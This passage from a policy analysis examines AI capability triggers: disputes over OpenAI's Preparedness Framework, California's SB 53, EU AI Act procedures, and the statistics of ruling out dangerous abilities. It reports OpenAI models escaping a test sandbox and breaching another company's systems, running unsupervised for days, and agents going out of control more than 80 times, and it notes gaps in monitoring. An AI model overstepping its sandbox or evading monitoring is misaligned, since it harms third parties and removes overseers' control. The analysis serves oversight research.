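OpenAI has a reasonable argument based on the safeguards' purpose. Its framework lists each safeguard beside the risk it is meant to reduce, and links the risk of a model escaping control to autonomy. But the phrase "in conjunction with" appears only in the description of the risk, not in the list of safeguards. The entry on long-range autonomy also weighs against OpenAI's reading. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote in a post on X, carried by Fortune, that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a less partisan source written well before the dispute, read the framework as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

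Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not shown it in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But the company admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for this ability. The same document describes "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks and reports that US government testers saw the model keep making progress over tens of hours. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

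OpenAI applied two standards of proof to the same model. It treated cyber ability as present because it couldn't rule that out, and long-range autonomy as absent because nobody had demonstrated it. If it had also treated autonomy as present unless ruled out, it would have needed the disputed safeguard under either reading of the text.

OpenAI probably didn't have a good enough safeguards report on internal use. It monitored all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, but only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for such a report. The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether the requirement applied, which a judge could have decided from a few pages of text and some test results.

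### What California's attorney general did

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. When Fortune asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By late 2026 it had announced no case about that model.

The office did act after July, when OpenAI's models breached another company's systems during a test. SB 53 was little help. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that the law didn't require OpenAI to report the breach, because a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures somebody. In August OpenAI's global affairs team said the law should go further, Fortune reported, although the company had lobbied against it a year earlier.

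By the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its internal policies and gave investigators little beyond what was already public. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

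This is a sensible way to sue, because a judge can decide whether OpenAI misled people or endangered the public without deciding what any model could do. It also means that the state could win without anyone learning more about the High and Critical thresholds. The framework might serve as evidence of what OpenAI promised, but its thresholds would not decide the outcome.

Private groups have an even harder time getting a court to consider the threshold question. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that month. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same consumer statute as the state. That statute requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, so the groups may have to prove such a loss before a judge considers safety.

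It is also not entirely clear which OpenAI document the law would enforce. In February Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, but in a July article called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. Between those dates, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the law. A court asked to enforce the Preparedness Framework might first have to decide whether SB 53 covers it.

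### Had OpenAI's models already reached Critical?

OpenAI's duty to halt development would have applied in July if either model in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol or the more capable unreleased one, had reached Critical. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, cites three people who suspected that one had. Calvin thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a "plain reading" of the framework would put the models at Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the breach didn't count, OpenAI owed the public an explanation of how the threshold worked.

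Johnston also saw how OpenAI might answer. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems, and it wasn't clear that the flaws in this case were severe enough. It would also be hard to show from one incident that a model could do this to many systems.

The critics had a better argument under the other half of the definition, which covers a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. A single attack could be enough to show that ability. OpenAI could still have argued that the strategy wasn't new or that the target wasn't well protected, and the framework defines neither term precisely enough to settle the dispute.

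OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review involving outside advisers and overseen by a committee of OpenAI's board. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra and said it had assessed earlier models, including Sol, as High. It said Astra had played no part in the breach, but it gave no rating for the unreleased model that was involved, which was the one Calvin had asked about.

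No outside body had the authority to classify that model, since OpenAI certifies its own models. The critics could ask questions in the press or complain to the attorney general, who might sue. But a court would then have had to work out what the model had been able to do, even though OpenAI had since deactivated it.

The dispute also reopened the February argument. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks much like long-range autonomy, so Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. On 18 August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or every use of a model with tools. By then it had extended the monitoring and paused part of its work on Astra. The critics got much of what they wanted, but only after an accident, and no one ruled on which obligations OpenAI had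 been under.

Fifteen other state attorneys general took a different approach, telling OpenAI in a letter of 3 August to stop internal tests that push models toward advanced attacks until it "shows that it can conduct such activities in a controlled and responsible way" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). That would have put the burden of proof on OpenAI, but a letter can't impose one. The officials cited consumer protection and data privacy as their legal grounds and didn't mention the company's thresholds.

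### How a developer can contest a finding in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets out a procedure for contesting a trigger. Under Article 52(1), a provider whose model enters the systemic-risk class by passing 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. Article 52(2) lets the provider include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" in the notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission is not persuaded, it rejects the arguments under Article 52(3) and the model stays in the class.

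The Commission has no deadline for its answer, and nothing in Article 52 suspends the provider's duties in the meantime, so delay burdens the provider rather than the public. In California, by contrast, delay by the attorney general leaves the developer free to act on its own reading.

If the Commission designates a smaller model under Article 52(4), it must justify the decision. The provider can request a reassessment under Article 52(5) six months after the designation at the earliest, and must wait another six months after each refusal before asking again. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. A provider that thinks the original designation was wrong must therefore go to court to challenge it.

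Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the provider has two months, plus a standard ten days, to ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the decision. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under Article 278, the decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. To get a suspension, the provider has to show that its case has some merit and that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable damage.

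Europe's rules for large online platforms give some idea of how long such disputes take, because they also use a numerical presumption that companies can try to rebut. In September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act. ByteDance had passed the thresholds for market value and users, but argued that most of its value came from its business in China, which did not persuade the Commission. ByteDance sued in November, and the following February the court's president refused to suspend the decision. The General Court ruled for the Commission in July 2024, eight months after ByteDance sued, even though the case was expedited. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, contested its designation as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act in June 2023 and lost in September 2025, more than two years later.

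A frontier model can be replaced in less than eight months. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and by July its newest model was GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider that won in court would often get fewer obligations for a model it had already replaced, although the ruling might still help with the next one.

The Act also gives some parties more ways to complain than others. The scientific panel can send the Commission an alert under Article 90, and companies that build products on a model can file a complaint about a breach under Article 89. But if the Commission accepts a provider's rebuttal and removes a model from the class, an outside group that thinks the decision is dangerous has little chance in court, because it would have to show that the decision concerned it directly and individually, a test that campaign groups rarely pass.

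### What a procedure has to decide

These arrangements differ in who can complain, who has to prove what, which rule applies during the dispute and how soon the dispute ends.

| | OpenAI's framework alone | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can raise a dispute | Any employee, inside the company | Anyone can complain, but only the attorney general can sue | The provider, the scientific panel, and companies that build on the model |
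| Who carries the burden of proof | Nobody | The attorney general | The provider above 10^25 operations, the Commission below |
| What applies meanwhile | OpenAI's own reading | The developer's own reading, unless a judge intervenes | The stricter duties |
| How soon a ruling comes | No ruling | No deadline, probably years | No deadline for the Commission, then eight months to over two years in court |

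The burden of proof alone can decide a case. Suppose the evidence suggests a 30 percent chance that a model has long-range autonomy. California's attorney general would lose a case that depended on the model having this ability, because the state would have to show that a breach was more likely than not. A provider that had to rule out the ability would also lose, because a 30 percent chance is too high to dismiss.

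An attorney general could improve the odds by arguing about the wording rather than the model's abilities. American courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule would have favoured the Midas Project. SB 53 has no such rule, but a legislature could add one in a sentence. That would give companies a good reason to write clearer thresholds, though it might also lead them to write fewer.

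Because rulings come so late, the interim rule probably matters most. Suppose that operating without a safeguard that a model really needs does 40 units of harm a month, while applying a safeguard that it doesn't need costs the developer 4 units a month. With *p* as the chance that the model has reached the threshold, the safeguard should stay on during the dispute if:

*p* × 40 > (1 − *p*) × 4

That holds whenever *p* is above about 9 percent. At 30 percent, the expected loss from an eight-month dispute is 96 units without the safeguard and about 22 with it. These numbers are invented, but a longer dispute increases both losses in the same proportion, so a slow court makes either choice worse without changing which is better. For ordinary safeguards on dangerous abilities, the EU's default looks right. The answer might differ for a halt to all development, which would cause a loss of far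 more than 4 units if it proved unnecessary.

A legislature could also provide for quick provisional rulings. Either party to a British construction contract can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. Both sides must follow the decision until a court or arbitrator makes a final ruling, so a builder doesn't go bankrupt while waiting for one. Something similar could work for AI if adjudicators with the right skills and access were already in place when the dispute began. It would still be too slow to rely on alone, because OpenAI took only 25 days to go from its first warning about Astra to clearing the model for release.

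### A ruling two and a half years late

In the write-off of Credit Suisse's bonds, officials acted on a trigger first and a court examined it afterwards. Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, had sold Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which paid high interest because they could become worthless if the bank got into serious trouble. The contracts listed two triggers. One was a core capital ratio below 7 percent, and the other was a "viability event", which included extraordinary public support that improved the bank's capital and without which it would have failed.

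On Sunday 19 March 2023, with customers withdrawing money from Credit Suisse and the markets due to open the next morning, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over the bank. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered Credit Suisse to write off its AT1 bonds, about 16 billion francs' worth. Shareholders would normally lose everything before any bondholder did, but they received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

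The bank was far from the numerical trigger, since it had reported a ratio of about 14 percent at the end of 2022. FINMA relied on the viability event, citing the state's guarantee of emergency loans to the bank, and on an emergency decree the government had issued that weekend. About 3,000 bondholders appealed.

The Federal Administrative Court ruled on 1 October 2025 that no viability event had occurred, so on its view the write-off was a false trigger. The bank had met its capital requirements, and the state had supported it with cash (liquidity) rather than capital. The court also found that the emergency decree was not a valid legal basis for FINMA's order, and it annulled the order.

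Deciding on a remedy was much harder. By then UBS had absorbed Credit Suisse, after agreeing a price on the assumption that the bonds were gone, and some of the original holders had sold their claims at a fraction of face value. The court did not order the bonds restored, leaving that question for later. FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, so the decision was not final while the appeal was pending.

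FINMA had a serious reason not to wait for a court, because a rescue that depended on a lawsuit would probably have collapsed on the Monday morning. A regulator with one night to act on a dangerous AI model would be in much the same position. If the court is right, the mistake lay partly in the wording. Years earlier, when nobody knew who would gain from the answer, lawyers could have settled whether emergency loans counted as support for the bank's capital. OpenAI could similarly have said in April 2025 whether its misalignment safeguards depended on autonomy.

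Bondholders can still be paid years later if the courts decide they should be. Mistakes in AI disputes would often be harder to reverse. A developer wrongly made to hold back a model for eight months could perhaps claim compensation, but it could not claim back its lead over competitors. If a developer wrongly published a model's weights, no court could get them back from everyone who had downloaded them. An interim rule for AI should therefore consider which mistake can be reversed as well as which is more likely. The case for making the developer wait until the dispute is over is clearest when it wants to publish weights.

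## When does a fixed date work better than a trigger?

If a law sets 2 December 2027 as its start date, no certifier or court has to decide whether the conditions for starting it have been met. But whoever picks the date has to forecast when people will need the rule and when they will be able to follow it. The European Union got that forecast wrong for most of its AI Act, and in 2026 it set new dates when it could have used a trigger instead.

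### August 2026 arrived before the standards

The AI Act's "high-risk" rules are separate from its rules for frontier models and depend on how people use a system, not on how capable it is. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, education, policing and border control. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. Providers of both kinds of system must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

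Engineers can't do much with a word like "robustness" until someone specifies which tests to run. European standards bodies do this by writing harmonised standards, and the law presumes that a company following one complies. The standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the AI standards. Many governments were also slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would check products.

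The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, therefore tied the start of the rules to a Commission decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" existed. These could include harmonised standards, Commission guidelines, or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. The rules would start six months after the decision for Annex III and twelve months after it for Annex I. If the Commission did not issue a decision in time, the rules would start on backstop dates.

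| Rules | Start in the 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

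This trigger would have measured readiness to comply rather than AI capability, but it had a threshold ("adequate measures"), a certifier (the Commission) and backstop dates. The trigger could not have changed much. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. If that law had contained the trigger and the Commission had signed its decision the same day, the Annex III rules would have started on 27 January 2027, about ten months before the backstop date. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed their start date.

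### Why Parliament and the Council refused

Both lawmaking bodies dropped the trigger within four months and made the Commission's backstop dates the only dates. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 13 March 2026. Parliament's two lead committees followed five days later, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The committees' report, the European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives "legal certainty and predictability" as the reason. Both bodies were concerned about not knowing when the rules would take effect, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

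Recital 40 of the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains the delay. The missing standards and authorities threatened to raise costs so much that the August 2026 date was no longer justified, and the new dates would give companies time to adapt. The recital adds that the Commission should have its support measures ready "in due time" to avoid further delays.

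Some companies that the trigger might have helped also disliked it. FESI, a federation of European sporting goods makers, had asked for "the removal of conditionality", according to a note published by the European Outdoor Group. A manufacturer that has to redesign a product, book a certification body and train its staff can plan backwards from a fixed date. Under the trigger, it could have prepared for the earliest possible start and perhaps spent the money months too soon, or waited for the decision and then done everything in six or twelve months.

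Another weakness, which the official texts do not mention, is that the Commission would have been judging its own work. It writes the guidelines, requests the standards and can adopt the common specifications, and the proposal did not define "adequate". Companies would have pressed it to find these measures inadequate, and consumer groups to find them adequate. The backstop dates would have limited the damage, since the Commission could not have postponed the rules beyond them.

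The Commission never formally compared its trigger with fixed dates. It published no impact assessment because it said the changes were technical and left no policy options that it could "meaningfully" test. Parliament and the Council then replaced the trigger with fixed dates.

The lawmakers kept some pressure on the Commission by giving it deadlines. Under the final law, it should publish guidelines for high-risk products by 1 August 2027, a year before those rules apply, and a template for monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had wanted to go further and require common specifications by 2 December 2027, in case the standards were still missing. That would have been little use to companies covered by Annex III, which had to comply from the same day.

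Dates are also easier to negotiate than definitions. For marking AI-generated content, the Commission proposed giving systems already on sale a six-month grace period, Parliament wanted three months, and they settled on four. Two sides that disagree about what counts as "adequate measures" or a dangerous ability have no number in between to settle on.

### How fixed is a fixed date?

The new law took effect six days before the old deadline. Inside Privacy had warned in March that if lawmakers missed that deadline, the original rules would apply, probably before the standards were ready. For more than eight months after the Commission's proposal, companies faced a legal deadline that they strongly suspected would move. Waiting turned out to be the right choice, since companies that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 had hurried unnecessarily. More companies will probably wait the next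 time a deadline looks difficult.

Other legislatures have also set fixed dates that were later postponed. In 2005 the US Congress passed the REAL ID Act, which set security standards for driving licences that people use to board planes. The original deadline was May 2008, but after repeated extensions the government began enforcing the rule at airports in May 2025. The EU had too few approved bodies to certify products under its 2017 regulation on medical devices, so in 2023 it extended some of the deadlines to the end of 2028.

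Fixed dates hold when preparation is nearly finished. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on time in August 2025, although the code of practice explaining how to meet them had come out only three weeks earlier, more than two months late. The date held because a few large developers had to comply, and they had helped draft the code.

A date known years ahead also gives companies time to release products before the rules apply. Under the AI Act, a company that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules start can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Postponing the Annex III date by 16 months therefore added 16 months' worth of new systems to those that may never have to comply. A trigger with six months' notice would have left less time for this, though companies that expected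 it could still have rushed to release systems before it took effect.

### What carries over to AI capability

The legal certainty objection to capability triggers is weaker for frontier developers. A developer sees its own test results first and can often tell that a model is approaching a threshold, as OpenAI did with biology in 2025. Under the Commission's proposal, by contrast, companies would have been waiting for a decision made in Brussels. The objection still applies fully to everyone else, such as a hospital that uses the model and would learn of new restrictions only when they started.

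The harm from delay also depends on the risk. A biased hiring tool does about as much harm in one month as in the next, so postponing the rules by a year adds roughly a year's worth of that harm. By contrast, AI can't do harm by coaching a novice through making a pathogen until a model has that ability, but the harm may then be great, so a date set a year too late could miss the only period that mattered.

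A government partly controls how ready it is, because it can hire more people to write standards or name its authorities sooner. A fixed date gives both the government and companies a deadline, as some of the EU's new dates do. Waiting for a dangerous model to appear does not make a government ready to respond any sooner.

The most useful lesson for capability triggers is probably that legislatures can set fixed dates for the preparation and use the trigger only for the duty itself. Before a model reaches the threshold, somebody must have built the tests, trained the assessors and decided which safeguards are good enough. California's criteria for approving independent assessors, for instance, aren't due until January 2028. If a law required a model to go to an approved assessor as soon as it showed a dangerous ability, and one did so in mid-2027, the duty would start before anyone could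 carry it out, much as nearly happened with the EU's rules.

### Waiting until compliance is cheap

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, proposes another kind of readiness trigger. Under its "automatability trigger", a rule takes effect only when AI systems can do most of the compliance work at a low cost. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to be able to test models for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, write transparency reports and deal with regulators. They generally place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, which may explain why the proposal limits the cost of regulation but still gives people who worry about AI a law that is already on the books.

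Compute thresholds and revenue tests exempt companies that can't afford to comply. An automatability trigger would instead limit the cost of compliance for every company the rule covers. O'Keefe and Frazier think it would also encourage people to build tools that automate compliance, since a company that finished one would create a market for it by triggering the rule.

Their sample law would ban unauthorised exports of the weights of certain models. A model would have to meet two tests:

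- Its training used more than $10 million of compute.
- It makes a person without advanced training in synthetic biology 50 percent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halves the cost, compared with the same person using the internet but no such model.

Today that second test mostly requires human experts, whom large companies can afford but small ones may not. The ban would therefore wait until the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system met limits of 1 percent error in each direction and a cost of $10,000 per model. The system would also have to be available to every company on fair terms and produce a summary that a human reviewer could easily interpret. O'Keefe and Frazier put these numbers in brackets, as examples for a legislature to adjust.

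Companies could easily afford tests at the $10,000 price limit, which is 0.1 percent of the $10 million that the smallest covered model costs to train. The error rates are harder to interpret. Suppose companies test 1,000 models and five of them are dangerous. A system that just met the standard would catch all five most of the time, but it would also flag about ten of the 995 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the flagged models would be harmless, so human experts would still have to review them, which is presumably why the clause requires a readable summary. The $10,000 limit doesn't include the cost of the experts' time.

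The danger also needs a clearer definition before anyone can automate a test for it. If a novice's chance of success rises from 2 percent to 3 percent, that is a relative increase of half, or an absolute increase of one percentage point. Many models might qualify as dangerous if the definition uses the relative increase, but almost none would if it uses the absolute one.

O'Keefe and Frazier accept that the ban may start too late, because AI may be able to help make a pathogen before it can cheaply detect which models give that help. They say that how desirable such a trigger is depends heavily on whether policymakers are more afraid of acting too early or too late. In their example, the risk seems almost certain to come first, because checking the detection system's miss rate takes hundreds of dangerous models. Unless researchers build those models on purpose, the Secretary could make the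 finding that starts the ban only after the kind of model the law was meant to contain already existed.

A trigger that waits for compliance to become cheap suits only some kinds of rule. *Automated Compliance* gives the example of a six-month "adaptation buffer" in which a developer may not distribute the weights of its best model. AI can't shorten those six months. Guarding a data centre needs people or locks, and some tests need human volunteers. A company that halts development loses time and revenue, and automating its paperwork wouldn't reduce those losses. A rule that required a halt but waited for compliance to become cheap might therefore never take effect.

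The Commission's readiness trigger had backstop dates, but the sample clause has none. Adding one ("and in any case from 1 January 2029") would limit the danger that O'Keefe and Frazier concede, though some companies might then have to pay for expensive human testing. It would also address AI developers' incentive to delay the automated test. An outside firm would profit from finishing the test, but the developers with the best models for building it would face the ban. For transparency reports and incident monitoring, where starting a year late would do limited damage, the trigger is more attractive even without a backstop.

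### What happens to laws that expire

Legislatures also use dates to end rules, and there is more research on these sunset clauses than on triggers. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel found that bills in the US Congress of 2007 and 2008 were more likely to pass if they had a sunset clause. A legislator who doubts a bill can accept it more easily for five years than permanently. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, because lawmakers can act early and then decide again once they know more.

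That second decision often goes less well than the theory suggests. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about 35 states had followed by the early 1980s. Their legislatures had to review each agency by a set date or let it close. A 1990 survey by Richard Kearney found that about a third of these states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. The reviews took legislators a lot of time and closed few important agencies.

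Sunsets also give lobbyists regular work. Rebecca Kysar, a tax law scholar, argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiring tax breaks let politicians collect contributions each time a renewal comes up. Congress created a tax credit for research spending in 1981 and extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. The credit had supporters throughout, but they had to keep paying people to lobby for its renewal.

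In 2017, Congress made the cut in corporate tax permanent but set most of the tax cuts for individuals to expire at the end of 2025, largely because Senate budget rules limited how much the bill could add to later deficits. The date had nothing to do with learning whether the cuts worked. In July 2025, facing a large tax increase in January if it did nothing, Congress made most of the individual cuts permanent.

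The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is closer to AI policy. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with the government and each other, and it was due to expire on 30 September 2025. It had support from both parties, and a House committee had approved a ten-year renewal that month. But the senator who chaired the responsible committee wanted changes and blocked a quick extension, and then the government shut down. The protections lapsed for six weeks, until the law that ended the shutdown revived them, but only until 30 January 2026.

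The act lapsed because Congress failed to decide in time, not because it had judged the act a bad idea. An AI safeguard with a sunset would face the same risk, since its opponents would only have to delay a vote. Deadlock would have the opposite effect on the House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. The override would end, which would favour the states, and companies that want a single national rule would have to win a second vote. A legislature that expects deadlock should put sunsets on the provisions it would rather let lapse than keep in force without a new vote.

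Sunsets might be more useful for numbers than for duties. A clause could lower the compute threshold in the state laws from 10^26 to 10^25 in 2030 unless the legislature sets another figure. Developers would then have a reason to ask for a review, and the duty would remain in force even if the review never happened.

### A forecast or a measurement

A fixed date depends on a forecast of AI progress, and those forecasts have been poor. Even Cotra, who measures AI systems at METR, published an essay this year titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A legislature trying in 2024 to pick the month when a model would reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity would have been guessing, and would probably have been off by years.

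A trigger doesn't require a forecast, but it depends on a measurement, which can be as uncertain as METR's time horizons. Doubts about a measurement tend to shrink as testers gather evidence, however. OpenAI, for example, settled its doubts about Astra within a month. A date based on a wrong forecast stays wrong until the legislature changes it.

Dates are clearly harder to abuse than triggers in one respect, because postponing a legal date is a public process. To postpone the high-risk rules, the EU's institutions had to publish a proposal, give reasons, vote and publish the result. Critics responded on the first day, when Euronews (2025) reported both the complaint that the plan was deregulation and a technology lobby's complaint that it did not go far enough. When a trigger depends on a company's finding about its own model, the company can postpone it by saying nothing.

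How much the accuracy of the forecast matters depends on the rule.

| Rule | If it starts too early | If it starts too late | Sensible start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Some paperwork | Outsiders can't check a company's promises | At once, or on a date |
| Set up a public testing institute | Staff with too little to do | Nobody can certify a trigger | A date |
| Meet requirements for hiring software | Costs before standards exist | Steady harm to applicants | A date, with deadlines for the standards |
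| Protect model weights against skilled thieves | Heavy spending for little benefit | A thief may keep the weights for good | A trigger, with a backstop date |
| Halt development | Months of progress lost for nothing | Possibly a catastrophe | A trigger |

A fixed date works well for a rule that costs little to comply with, because the rule can start early and a forecast that is wrong by two years then does little harm. California, New York and Illinois each set a starting date for the duty to publish frameworks. Dates also suited OpenAI and Microsoft once their dispute over AGI had become one about how to divide money.

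The case for a trigger is strongest for the rules at the bottom of the table, where starting too early or too late would do serious harm. Hardly anyone would vote today for a law that halts AI development on 1 January 2029 whatever the models can do by then. Some of the same people might vote for a halt that depends on models reaching a stated capability, as OpenAI promised in its framework. For rules like that, the alternative to a trigger is usually no rule, not a fixed date.

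## Which designs hold up when measurement is uncertain or gamed?

A rule as strict as a halt to development will probably need a trigger. But tests can miss a dangerous ability, and the company that runs them often benefits when they do. A trigger that requires proof of danger handles both problems badly. Triggers hold up better if the developer has to show that a model is below the threshold, if any one of several measures can start the rule, and if the rule starts by an early backstop date even when no measure has triggered it. If tests miss too many dangerous models, a legislature does better to start the rule at once than to wait for a trigger.

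### What it takes to rule out an ability

Suppose a law applies to any model that gives a novice at least a 10 percent chance of finishing a harmless laboratory exercise that is about as hard as making a weapon. Ten novices try the exercise with a model's help, and all of them fail. The law might still apply to the model, because even if the true success rate were 20 percent, all ten would fail about 11 percent of the time.

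If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Evaluators who want 95 percent confidence look for the rate at which this would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, evaluators can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only success rates above about 26 percent. The model might still succeed one time in four.

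| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest success rate still possible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | Just under 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The formula is standard. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies it to AI systems that control simulated robots, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same reasoning to get the figure of 299.

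With only ten attempts, whether the law applies depends more on the standard of proof than on the results. At least four of the ten novices would have to succeed to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is above 10 percent, so a law that requires this proof would not cover the model after three successes. A law that applies unless a rate above 10 percent can be ruled out with the same confidence would cover the model even if no novice succeeded.

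The two standards also give developers opposite incentives. Under a proof standard, a developer that runs few tests will probably escape the rule, because a few tests are unlikely to prove much. Under a rule-out standard, the developer has to run more tests to escape it. In this example it would need 29 attempts by novices with no successes, or 46 with one success.

The malicious novice in Karnofsky's example had about $50,000 and six months. Running 29 trials on that scale would cost about $1.5 million, far less than training a frontier model. Time is the harder constraint, since the model may no longer be at the frontier when a six-month trial ends. Developers therefore use quicker tests, which reintroduce some of the uncertainty.

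### A clean record covers a limited number of attempts

Ruling out success on one attempt is also weak evidence that a model will fail if it can keep trying. In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers divided the task of implementing a research paper into four steps and gave two Gemini models ten attempts at each step, starting from a prepared position. Each model failed all forty attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how many single-step attempts in real use such a record covers if the chance of completing the task must stay below 1 percent at 97.5 percent confidence.

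The answer is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but ten if the agent keeps its progress. Forty failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 8.8 percent on every step. At that rate, an agent that has to start again after each failure has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of getting the four successes in a row it needs. An agent that saves its progress needs to succeed only once at each step, however many tries that takes.

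A certificate that a model is below a threshold should therefore state how many attempts it covers and whether the agent can save its work. Even then, the certificate depends on assumptions that the test can't check. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the prepared positions are no harder than the ones an agent reaches by itself, and that past failures and successes don't change the agent's chances.

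Rare harms are the hardest to rule out. Kaur considers AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in a thousand will still pass all 520 about 59 percent of the time, and a model with half that rate will pass about 77 percent of the time, so a perfect score does little to distinguish them. The same test is quite informative for harms that occur at a rate of 1 percent.

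Kaur proposes using better testers instead of more questions. Suppose a team could draw out dangerous behaviour nine times in ten from a dangerous model, but only one time in ten from a safe one. If the team tried once and failed, the odds that the model is dangerous would fall by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of one in a thousand, a fixed list would need about 4,400 questions to reduce the odds as much. A law with a rule-out standard should therefore set requirements for the testers' skill as well as the number of tests.

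Companies' actual rule-out decisions have been much less tidy. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, which METR criticised, because the company's models had saturated most of its tests of automated research. One question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Sixteen such answers can't rule out a 10 percent chance, or even a 40 percent one.

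Five employees first gave a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four said that the chance was below 50 percent, and one never answered directly. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

Anthropic has also used human-run tests to conclude that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce experts needed for a new biological or chemical weapon. An independent review by MCNAIR (2026) pointed out that this decision depended heavily on those tests.

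Anthropic's May 2025 rule for stronger safeguards shows how a company can word a rule-out standard. Anthropic applied the safeguards to models that reached a threshold and to those it had "not yet determined" to be "sufficiently far below" it. It could remove them if later tests showed that the model had not passed the threshold. A rule-out standard needs a provision like this, because otherwise one inconclusive test could impose a rule permanently.

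### How people can game a trigger

#### Weak tests and chosen scores

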